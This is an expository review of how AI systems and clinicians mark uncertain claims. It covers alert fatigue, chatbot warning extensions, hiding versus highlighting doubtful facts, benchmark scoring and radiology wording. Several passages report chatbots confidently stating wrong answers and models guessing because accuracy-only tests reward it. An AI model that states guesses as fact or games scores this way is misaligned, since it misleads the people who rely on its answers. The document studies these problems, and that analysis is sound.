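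Clinicians often have good reasons to override an alert, so such figures alone don't prove fatigue. Reviewers in Poly and colleagues' studies judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The most common reasons were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The rates varied greatly with the type of alert. For drug allergies, at least 63% of overrides were judged appropriate in every study that reported a figure, while for drug interactions the range was 0% to 95%.

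Sometimes the problem is the alerts themselves. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 of the 382 alerts reviewed (7%) were clinically relevant. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure doesn't represent the whole hospital. Still, it is about half the precision of the invented detector at a 2% error rate, and a doctor would have been sensible to ignore most of those alerts.

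A clinician who overrides an alert may still act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 times. In 650 of those overrides, they explained that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If they did, the alert had worked. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or inattention.

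Some overrides put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports on practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts about drug interactions. Clinicians there still overrode 60% of the alerts that remained. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most often and judged about a third inappropriate, with risks that included heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at harm from drugs linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

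Alert fatigue in the strict sense means that people respond less to a warning because of the warnings that came before it. An override rate alone can't show this, because it may have been just as high on the first day. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separated two possible causes: overload, when people have too much to sort through at once, and desensitisation, when they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The evidence for desensitisation was weak, since acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new alerts. The evidence for overload was stronger, and *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* summarises the work as showing that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per patient visit.

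*Public health communications and alert fatigue* measured fatigue more directly, by testing whether clinicians remembered messages from public health authorities. Each additional message per week cut the odds of recalling a particular message by 41%. For someone with a 50% chance of remembering it, that means a drop to 37%. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 61%.

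A well-targeted alert can stay effective for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them slower to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with no significant change in between. They accepted only 40% when the patient had already had such a drug, compared with 96% for the remaining patients, as calculated from the published counts. This difference is strong evidence that clinicians were still reading the alerts, although it doesn't prove that they were right to override them.

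The most obvious remedy is to remove unhelpful alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and brought it back with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept them.

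Other remedies include ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason before anyone can override the most serious, and using software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that each has so far proved feasible only in single-site studies. The last seems risky for marks, because a system that hides whatever a reader ignores would also hide warnings the reader should have heeded.

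Complaints don't reliably show whether warnings still work. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts.

A hospital alert often interrupts the doctor's work until someone clicks it, while a reader can easily skip a phrase marked in colour. False alarms are therefore less disruptive in prose, but correct warnings are easier to miss.

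### Warnings in everyday chatbot use

The closest thing to a field test for chatbots is *SAFETY NUDGES* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), which gave a browser extension to 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude for two weeks. A second language model checked each reply for 14 kinds of problem, including invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. When it found one, the extension put a warning below the reply and, where possible, highlighted the passage. The extension hid its warnings in the first week and showed them in the second.

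In the second week, it flagged 1,537 of 3,503 replies, or 43.9%. Many of these warnings repeated a concern from a few replies earlier, and grouping the repeats leaves 1,094 separate warnings. Of the warnings that participants rated, they found 67% helpful, and 33 of the 45 participants thought the frequency was about right. But 13 people described warnings as false, irrelevant, inconsistent or overly cautious, and 13 described them as excessive, repetitive, distracting or badly timed. Six people made both complaints. Some of the disputed warnings arose because the second model lacked information about what the chatbot could do, such as browse the web or read an uploaded file.

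These opinions may be more favourable than those of ordinary users, because participants could earn up to $40 extra by rating at least 25 warnings, which gave them a reason to keep reading. The warnings had little visible effect on the conversations. After a flagged reply, participants asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot 10.8% of the time when they could see the warning and 8.7% when they couldn't, a difference that was not significant.

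Participants saw the warnings for only about a week, and Elangovan and colleagues write that longer studies are needed to learn whether attention lasts once the novelty wears off. Nobody seems to have measured fatigue from marks in AI-written text over several weeks. The hospital studies give good reason to expect that too many needless marks will do harm, but they can't be used to set a safe number of marks per page or a minimum precision.

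A threshold of zero would mark every claim, as the standing notice near a chatbot's text box does. The notice's precision is therefore the model's error rate. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, 186 fourth-year medical students assessed three cases that the researchers had written to fit either of two diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, the students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Some also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

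Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that the notice did not change how far students followed the advice. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial measured how much the advice influenced students, not whether they could spot errors. But the result fits Blanchard and colleagues' review, in which general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions compared. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

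### What readers infer from the absence of a mark

Marks can also change what readers think of the text around them. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false news items carry a warning, people become more inclined to believe the items without one, and called this the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that people assume the unlabelled items have passed a fact-check, though many may never have had one. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, so a help page about marks might not prevent it.

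Readers have reason to trust an unmarked claim somewhat more than they would if the text had no marks at all. In the example with a 10% error rate, an unmarked claim has a 3% chance of being wrong at the middle threshold. At the high threshold the chance is 6.7%, so the absence of a mark means much less. Readers can't see the threshold, so they may trust unmarked text equally in both cases.

Experiments with "AI-generated" labels give conflicting results. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in Europe and the United States whether the claims in news posts with images were true. Labelling AI-generated images raised the share of false claims that people correctly rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%. But it also made people more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled images. Overall, people became slightly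 worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, although it only meant that the image was AI-generated.

Other studies found no such side effects, or found different ones. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed one news article to each person in a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. A label attributing the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but didn't make people more worried about misinformation in general. Because each person saw only one article, the experiment couldn't test whether labels make unlabelled articles more believable. Earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues cite had conflicting results even on whether a label makes the labelled text less credible.

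A warning can also make people more suspicious of authentic information, as well as misinformation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hoes and colleagues in which measures against misinformation had this effect.

A label's wording also affects the outcome. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels about how a post was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the second kind was better suited to discouraging people from sharing them. The second kind is also closer to an uncertainty mark, because it concerns the post's content rather than its origin.

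All these experiments concern news, social media posts or images, where the items usually come from different people. The claims in a chatbot's answer all come from one system, so when one is marked, readers may conclude either that the system has checked the rest or that it is unreliable in general.

There is some evidence for both reactions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who had seen first-person hedges on some answers were less likely to be misled by unhedged wrong answers. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37% when hedges appeared only on wrong moves, but rose from 56% to 62% when the hedges came from the model's own uncertainty. They don't report statistical tests of these two changes, and the second is small enough to be chance.

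Users of the browser extension tended to trust replies that had no warning. One participant felt more comfortable trusting them. When the extension found no problems, it displayed "No issues detected" in green, and another participant said this "makes me trust the information more." The message meant only that one language model had checked for certain problems and found none. A system that leaves correct claims unmarked at least avoids giving an explicit assurance that the text has no issues.

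None of these studies measured belief in an unmarked claim next to a marked one in the same paragraph, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The effect would matter most for systems that show few marks. Suppose readers would catch 30 of 100 errors without marks, and 80% of any errors that are marked. At the high threshold, 36 errors are marked, and readers catch 29 of them. If they keep checking the unmarked text as before, they catch another 19. If they assume the unmarked text is safe, they catch only the 29, about the same as without marks. At the middle threshold, they would catch 60 errors even if they checked only the marked text.

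## Marking compared with checking, omitting or declining

Marking a doubtful claim leaves it in the text for the reader to judge. The system could instead look the claim up, leave it out, say something vaguer but safer, ask what the user needs, or decline to answer. Looking it up is usually best when a search takes little effort and is likely to work. Otherwise the choice depends mostly on how much harm a wrong claim could do and whether the reader can check it.

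### Five alternatives for one population figure

Suppose again that the system gives "6.1 million" a 60% chance of being right. The table shows how each option would affect the last sentence of the Paraguay answer.

| Option | What the reader sees | What the reader gains | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark it | It probably has a population of 6.1 million. | A figure, and a reason for caution | Time spent checking, or the risk of not checking |
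| Look it up | Worldometer's estimate for January 2025 is about 7 million. | A newer figure with a date and a source | A short wait, and the search may fail |
| Leave it out | Nothing after the sentence about the capital, currency and neighbour. | No risk of a wrong figure | A fact they may have wanted |
| Be vaguer | It has between 6 and 7 million people. | A claim that fits both the census and the newer estimate | Precision |
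| Ask | Do you need the census count or a current estimate? | A figure that suits their purpose | Time, since they have no figure yet |
| Decline | I don't know Paraguay's current population. | No risk of a wrong figure | Even a rough idea of the country's size |

Someone who asked for a few facts won't miss the population, so leaving it out does little harm. Leaving out an item does more harm in a list that readers expect to be complete. If the system is unsure about Bolivia and writes "Paraguay borders Brazil and Argentina", the sentence is true, but most readers will conclude that Paraguay has two neighbours when it has three.

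Asking the user for clarification helps only when the system is unsure what the user wants. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, "What does PGGB stand for?" Each gave a different wrong answer, and none asked where the user had seen the abbreviation, which might have settled its meaning. But a user who asks for someone's birthday can't supply the missing date.

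### Hiding doubtful content from readers

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared marking with two ways of hiding doubtful content. Their participants were 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers work. Each participant played a journalist and read four short biographies by ChatGPT, each with a link to its subject's Wikipedia page. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were false. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct.

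Five groups each saw a different version of the text. The first saw the original, the second saw the false facts highlighted in orange, and the third saw the true facts highlighted in blue. The fourth saw "[..]" in place of the false facts. For the fifth, the researchers made the false facts vague enough to be true, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

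| Version | Trust (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Both ways of hiding the false facts led to significantly more trust than the other three versions. They also led to significantly better judgments than highlighting the false facts, but not significantly better than the original text. The differences in how often people opened the link could be due to chance.

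The poor result for orange highlighting is surprising, because anyone who rejected every highlighted statement would have avoided all the false ones. Some participants may have taken the colour for emphasis. Hiding the facts made the task easier, since readers could do well by rejecting whatever the biography didn't support.

The extra trust was justified here because the hidden versions were more accurate. Human annotators had labelled every fact, and the researchers treated those labels as correct and corrected the vague versions by hand. A real detector would do worse. The invented detector from the previous section, which catches 75% of wrong claims and wrongly picks out 10% of correct ones, would leave about 108 false facts and 513 true ones from every 1,000 in these biographies. About one remaining fact in six would be false, and readers would lose 57 true ones.

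Higher trust is therefore the wrong aim by itself, and hiding errors removes some of the evidence readers need to judge how reliable the text is. A biography with nearly half its facts in orange strongly suggests that the system shouldn't be used for biographies. With those facts cut, the same system produces a shorter text that looks much more dependable. The "[..]" at least showed participants that something was missing, but a product could easily omit that marker.

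Participants also had little chance of noticing a harmful omission, because they knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies. They rated the cut version as slightly less complete than the original (3.07 against 3.45), but the difference could be due to chance. Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to flawed AI systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. They suggest letting readers uncover hidden content by hovering over the text. That would preserve the information, but in Wintle and colleagues' experiment on intelligence reports, fewer than half of the participants who could hover for a definition said they did.

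Vague wording has an advantage over both cutting and marking because a vaguer claim is always at least as likely to be true as the precise claim it replaces, and readers can take it at face value. Do and Geyer cite a method by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) that makes a model's text less and less specific until it has a high probability of being correct. It is difficult to know when to stop. "Between 6 and 7 million" is enough for someone who wants a rough idea of Paraguay's population, while "several million" is more likely to be true but tells them much less.

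### The honesty argument

Listeners usually assume that a speaker who states something flatly is sure of it. A system that flatly states "6.1 million" when it is 60% confident therefore misleads readers about how well supported the figure is, even if it turns out to be right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Someone who saw only one of these answers couldn't have known that the next would contradict it. Eikema and colleagues found a similar case in a small open model, which said without hedging that Bruce Beresford had directed a film called *Two of Us*. When told to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson instead and added that it couldn't be certain.

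Do and Geyer use a related principle to argue for hiding uncertain claims. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that cooperative speakers don't say things they believe are false or lack enough evidence for. This rules out stating an uncertain figure as fact, but it doesn't require leaving the figure out. A system with 60% confidence in a figure doesn't believe the figure is false, and it has enough evidence to say "it is probably 6.1 million".

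Honesty is a strong reason not to state doubtful claims as if they were certain. It is a weaker reason to mark them, because giving a range ("between 6 and 7 million") or admitting ignorance ("I don't know the current figure") is honest too. Unlike these alternatives, marking gives readers the system's best guess. Honesty also doesn't prevent errors in claims made with high confidence.

### Objections to leaving the doubt with the reader

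Marking a claim can leave users to do checking that the system could have done. If 1,000 people ask for Paraguay's population and each spends a minute checking the marked figure, together they spend nearly 17 hours on a figure the system could have looked up once and reused.

But without a mark, readers would have to check all five claims in the answer or risk accepting the wrong figure. Readers also have to do some checks themselves, either because they have records the system can't see or because they have a duty to verify a claim personally, as a lawyer does when filing a citation. The objection is therefore convincing when the system could easily have settled the doubt, but much less so when it has tried and failed.

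Marks can also protect a company from blame. If a marked claim is wrong, the company can point out that the answer said "probably", which makes it tempting to mark too many claims. But outsiders can check marks on individual claims. If a system marks 400 of its 1,000 claims and only ten of the 400 are wrong, an outside tester can show that most of the marks were needless. This only helps if somebody does the checking, and a percentage is easier to test than "may". Declining to answer protects a company even more, because it leaves no claim that could turn out to be wrong.

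Marks can make useful answers tiresome. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends in response to user feedback. The same update reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so OpenAI wasn't simply making the model sound more certain. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges helped people answer correctly but made them less keen to use the system.

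Developers can partly address this complaint by marking fewer claims and giving a reason for each doubt. They can't remove all the annoyance, because an effective mark makes the reader stop and think. Whether the interruption is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which users may not consider when they rate an answer.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI has had a rule on uncertainty since the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. The assistant should express uncertainty or hedge its final answer when a question is beyond its knowledge or reasoning, according to the draft as quoted in Virtualization Review (2024). OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) adds that in live conversations the assistant should ask about a very unclear request instead of guessing.

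Both rules have a low rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists them at "guideline" level in the February 2025 rules, below the rules against lying and factual errors, which are at "user" level. Guidelines were still at the bottom of the order of authority that OpenAI set out in September 2025. Someone who accepts the honesty argument might want the rule on uncertainty to rank as high as the rule against lying.

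The latest update in the release notes, from August 18, 2026, added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how the assistant should handle questions with false or unsupported premises.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, so needless hedges and overconfident statements are both faults. But this standard doesn't determine whether Claude should mark a doubtful claim or leave it out.

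OpenAI's ranking of outcomes puts a hedged right answer above no answer and a hedged wrong answer below it. It doesn't specify how much better or worse each outcome is, so it doesn't determine whether the system should give a figure that is 60% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, describe a simpler version of the ranking, from the December 2025 Model Spec, as vague.

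### Tests that reward guessing

OpenAI argued in September 2025 that even a clear rule may have little effect if developers choose between models using tests that reward the opposite behaviour. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while a model that says it doesn't know has none, so over thousands of questions the model that guesses scores higher.

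OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, the question set that Tao and colleagues used. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy despite making nearly three times as many errors. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51.

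The research paper behind the announcement, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit. The paper adds that web search doesn't remove the problem, because a model still scores better by guessing whenever its search fails to find a clear answer.

The paper's remedy is to state the penalty in the question. A model should answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

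$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With 60% confidence in the Paraguay figure, a model should answer if the target is 50%, where a mistake costs 1 point and the average gain is 0.2. It should decline if the target is 75%, where a mistake costs 3 points and answering loses 0.6 on average.

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects a simple way to reduce errors. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores.

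| Model | Right answers, without and with the method | Wrong answers, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The method removed far more wrong answers than right ones, except with Claude Opus 4.5, where the gain was smaller. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the method improved every model's score.

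Stating the penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question.

This supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution, though it doesn't show how much of a chatbot's overconfidence they cause. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state how sure they want a system to be, so a model that behaves well when given a penalty may still guess in everyday use. Scoring has also begun to change, and the researchers point to a "net score" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

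Such penalties favour declining to answer over marking an answer as uncertain. The scoring has only three categories (right, wrong and no answer), so "I'd guess 6.1 million" counts the same as a plain "6.1 million". Kalai and colleagues call this scoring deliberately simple and would like tests to handle such hedges.

*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) makes a related criticism of scores that ignore how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Suppose two models choose the same wrong option, one with 90% confidence and the other with 45%, and the second gives another 40% to "I don't know". An ordinary penalty is the same for both, while the paper's score depends on the whole spread. A developer who wants a model to mark uncertain claims well needs a test that gives credit for good marking, as Band and colleagues' training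 reward did for well-judged hedges.

### When each option works best

The sum behind these penalties can also compare marking with declining. Let $v$ be the value of a right figure to the reader and $h$ the harm of relying on a wrong one. If the reader will use a marked figure without checking it, giving the figure is better than declining when

$$p\,v > (1-p)\,h$$

At 60% confidence, marking a claim is better than omitting it if the harm from a wrong claim is less than 1.5 times the value of a right one. If the reader checks the claim and would catch 80% of errors, only a fifth of the harm remains, so the limit rises to 7.5 times the value. This ignores the effort of checking, but it shows that the choice depends heavily on whether the reader can check. A programmer can run a doubtful line of code, so it makes sense to include the line and mark it. Someone asking how many people a lift can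 safely carry may be unable to test the answer, and should get a figure only if the system has found a reliable source.

Low stakes are a reason to give a marked guess even to a reader who can't check it, as in the pub argument. Vague wording works when the reader doesn't need precision, but it has to err in the safe direction. If the system is sure that a lift can carry six people and unsure about eight, it can say "at least six". Saying "six to eight" would encourage someone to try eight. Leaving the claim out is reasonable when readers neither need it nor expect a complete list. Otherwise the system should tell them that something is missing.

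Searching becomes more worthwhile as the stakes rise, and the system does the work instead of the reader. It doesn't always remove the doubt, because sources can conflict, as they do on Paraguay's population. Someone ordering vaccines for the country needs both population figures, with their dates and a note that the figures conflict.

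## Marks in medical writing

Radiologists mark uncertain claims every day. One doctor reads a scan and writes "likely pneumonia" or "cannot exclude a fracture", and another doctor decides what to do. Surgery or a better scan often shows later what the patient had, so researchers can check the phrases against the truth. The phrases do distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, but some readers understand them differently from the writers, and radiologists have been slow to adopt official scales. There is much less evidence on marks in medical text drafted by AI.

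### What happened to patients behind each phrase

*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) compared 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital with the patients' final diagnoses. A radiologist sorted the reports by wording alone. "Normal appendix" counted as negative, "likely" or plain "appendicitis" as positive, and "cannot be excluded", "possible", "probable" and similar phrases as indeterminate. Appendicitis was present in 0.8% of the negative cases, 35.5% of the indeterminate ones and 95.2% of the positive ones. The 35.5% can't be applied to any single phrase, because the indeterminate group ranged from "less likely" to "probable".

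Two other radiologists then read the 152 indeterminate reports, without the scans, and judged what the writer had meant. They moved 33 reports to the negative group, and only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. About a fifth of the hedged reports therefore already contained enough information for a clearer answer. In one report, the writer said that appendicitis could not be excluded, but the reviewers concluded that the report described a normal appendix.

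| Report after rereading | Patients | Had surgery | Had appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 512 | 16 | 5 |
| Indeterminate | 119 | 73 | 53 |
| Positive | 352 | 344 | 335 |

The hospital's totals imply that every patient with appendicitis had surgery. If so, 20 of the 40 needless operations came from the indeterminate group, which made up only 12% of the reports. The figures give little support to Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues' suggestion that imprecise wording, more than real doubt, may have led to some of these operations. The 73 operations were on patients whose reports stayed indeterminate after a careful rereading, so the doubt was probably real. The 33 patients with needlessly vague reports are in the first row, where only 16 people had surgery.

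Radiologists' phrases are less well calibrated than the appendicitis figures might suggest. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) checked 2,662 chest X-ray reports against CT scans, which show more detail. They used a survey of radiologists to determine what each phrase was supposed to mean. When a report said "possibly", disease was present more often than the word implied, and when it said "likely", disease was present less often than implied. Radiologists tended to be underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists also favoured different words, with one preferring "may" and another "likely".

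Part of this pattern could come from errors in the data. A small language model extracted the diagnoses and was somewhat less accurate on the CT reports. Random errors in the reference diagnoses would make "possibly" look too cautious and "likely" look too bold, even if the radiologists had used both words perfectly.

The researchers also calculated which words each radiologist should replace. For fluid in the lungs, for example, some uses of "present" and "likely" should, by their calculation, be changed to "may". They don't know whether radiologists would accept such advice or could follow it. The right correction depends on the disease and the doctor. Similarly, in Liu and Cohan's tests of language models, the value of "I think" changed with the difficulty of the quiz.

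### "Consistent with" and "cannot exclude"

Doctors in different specialties mostly agree, on average, on what these phrases mean. In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021) asked 32 radiologists and 42 emergency doctors what probability each of 18 phrases conveyed. The two groups differed significantly on only one, "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability than emergency doctors did. With so few participants, the survey could have missed smaller differences.

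"Consistent with" causes similar trouble. Literally, it means only that the scan doesn't contradict a diagnosis, but many radiologists use it when they are sure. In a survey about cancer that had spread, radiologists took the phrase to mean a significantly higher probability than primary care doctors did.

Doctors also disagree more than their average ratings suggest. For *Communication in radiology* (2022), da Silva, Mendes and colleagues asked 56 radiologists and 50 other doctors at a Brazilian cancer centre to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). "Consistent" averaged 9.0 among radiologists and 8.7 among the others, but individual ranks went as low as 3 and 4. On average, the radiologists ranked "suspicious" well above "possible" (8.2 against 6.9), while the other doctors ranked it slightly below (7.4 against 7.8). Other doctors may therefore miss the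 greater concern a radiologist means to convey by choosing "suspicious" over "possible".

Patients increasingly read radiology reports themselves. In *Interpretive Differences Between Patients and Radiologists Regarding the Diagnostic Confidence*, Mityul, Gilcrease-Garcia and colleagues (2017) asked patients and radiologists how likely it was that cancer had spread, given various phrases. Patients gave the highest probability to "probably metastatic disease", which radiologists ranked sixth. Patients ranked "diagnostic for metastatic disease" only third, although it was the radiologists' first. Presumably patients knew the word "probably" and had to guess at "diagnostic for", so a hedge can alarm them more than a firm diagnosis does.

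Both groups ranked "cannot exclude cancer" last. That may be about right for many scans, but in the Bangkok reports, more than a third of the patients described with this kind of wording had appendicitis. The phrase is a poor mark because it fits any probability above zero. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes honest uncertainty from hedging, which it treats as a way to avoid commitment, and says that defensive hedging doesn't protect radiologists from liability.

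### Hospitals that adopted a scale

*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* describes a "2025 Certainty Scale" proposed by a panel of the American College of Radiology. On this scale, "very likely" means a probability above 95%, and "equivocal" means 25% to 75%. American intelligence analysts use "very likely" for 80–95%, and people in the health studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* put it at 84% on average. A doctor who hasn't seen the radiologists' scale will therefore probably take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the radiologist intended.

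Radiologists were slow to adopt such scales when hospitals introduced them. At one academic health system, 3.6% of the abdominal reports with certainty phrases included the scale after a month, and 40.1% did after two years. In a pilot, 12 volunteers increased their use of recommended terms from 80% to 86% of all certainty terms. Da Silva and colleagues report that Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, phased in its list over five years and ended up with broad support for it.

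There is evidence that the scores radiologists assign on such scales help distinguish patients who have a disease from those who don't. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* cites two studies, one on appendicitis and one on prostate cancer, in which higher certainty went with disease that laboratory tests later confirmed. These findings don't show whether the doctors who received the reports understood them better or whether their patients did better.

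A fixed grading scheme classed more scans as uncertain than radiologists did using their own judgment. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues also graded the Bangkok scans with a published scheme based on the appendix's width and three signs of inflammation. The scheme put 46% of the cases in its two middle categories, "possible" and "probable", while the radiologists had reported 15.5% as indeterminate. When the width limit was raised from 6 to 7 mm, the scheme put 28% in those two categories.

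Better information in a report may also change little about the patient's care. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* (Xanthos, 2026) describes a trial with 238,886 adults who had spine scans. Some of their doctors received reports with a note on how common the findings were, which could have shown that a worrying-looking result was normal. Over the next year, patients whose reports included the note received 0.7% less spine-related care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

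### Side effects that are "common" or "rare"

European medicine leaflets use five officially defined words to describe the chance of a side effect. These words aren't marks, but they are a good test of what happens when an official meaning is far from the ordinary one.

The last column comes from 1,003 adults in England, surveyed for *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side‐effect expectations?*

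| Word | Official frequency | Thought it likely or very likely to happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 51.9% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 45% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 4.1% |

Berry, Knapp and Raynor did much of the early work on how patients interpret words such as "common" and "rare" when they describe side effects. In their study of 120 patients taking statins, people who read that a side effect was "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for people who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) reports these figures along with two later web experiments, with 148 and 137 people, in which people again gave higher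 estimates when they read words instead of numbers. It also describes a study of 187 people in which plain frequencies such as "3 in 100" improved accuracy for two of four side effects and left readers more satisfied.

An average estimate of 18% for "rare" is at least 180 times the official figure. A few very high answers may have raised the average, which would also explain why the estimates from people who saw the number were still far too high. But the review of health studies also found a high average for the same word, 10%, so the error isn't limited to one group of patients.

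Overestimates can affect what people do. The meta-analysis *Words or numbers?* pooled seven comparisons and found that side effects weighed more heavily in decisions about taking a drug when readers saw words instead of numbers. The decisions were hypothetical, but a real patient who decided this way might refuse a useful medicine.

Adding a number to the word may not be enough to prevent misunderstanding. The English survey used the European Commission's combined wording, which puts a frequency beside each word, and nearly half of the participants still expected to get a "common" side effect. Ranges in brackets worked much better in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, probably because the intelligence scale's definitions were already close to the words' everyday meanings, unlike the Commission's definition of "common".

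Asking people which word suits a number can't fix the mismatch by itself. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 45% of participants called a risk of 1 in 200 "common", though the official term is "uncommon". Yet people who start from the word "common" imagine a risk far above 1 in 200. The participants chose among five words for frequencies from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20,000, so they may have simply spread the words across those frequencies.

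A chatbot that answers questions about medicines would do better to leave out the official words. It also needs to state the frequency separately from any doubt about it, as in "About 3 in 100 people get headaches, but I couldn't check that figure against the current leaflet."

### When "possibly" sounds like kindness

Doctors sometimes choose a weaker word to soften bad news. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the example of a doctor who says a tumour is "possibly" malignant when it probably is, and saves "probably" for near-certainty. Bonnefon and Villejoubert argued in 2006 that listeners expect this, so when "possibly" comes before a grave diagnosis, they may hear tact instead of doubt and assume a higher probability.

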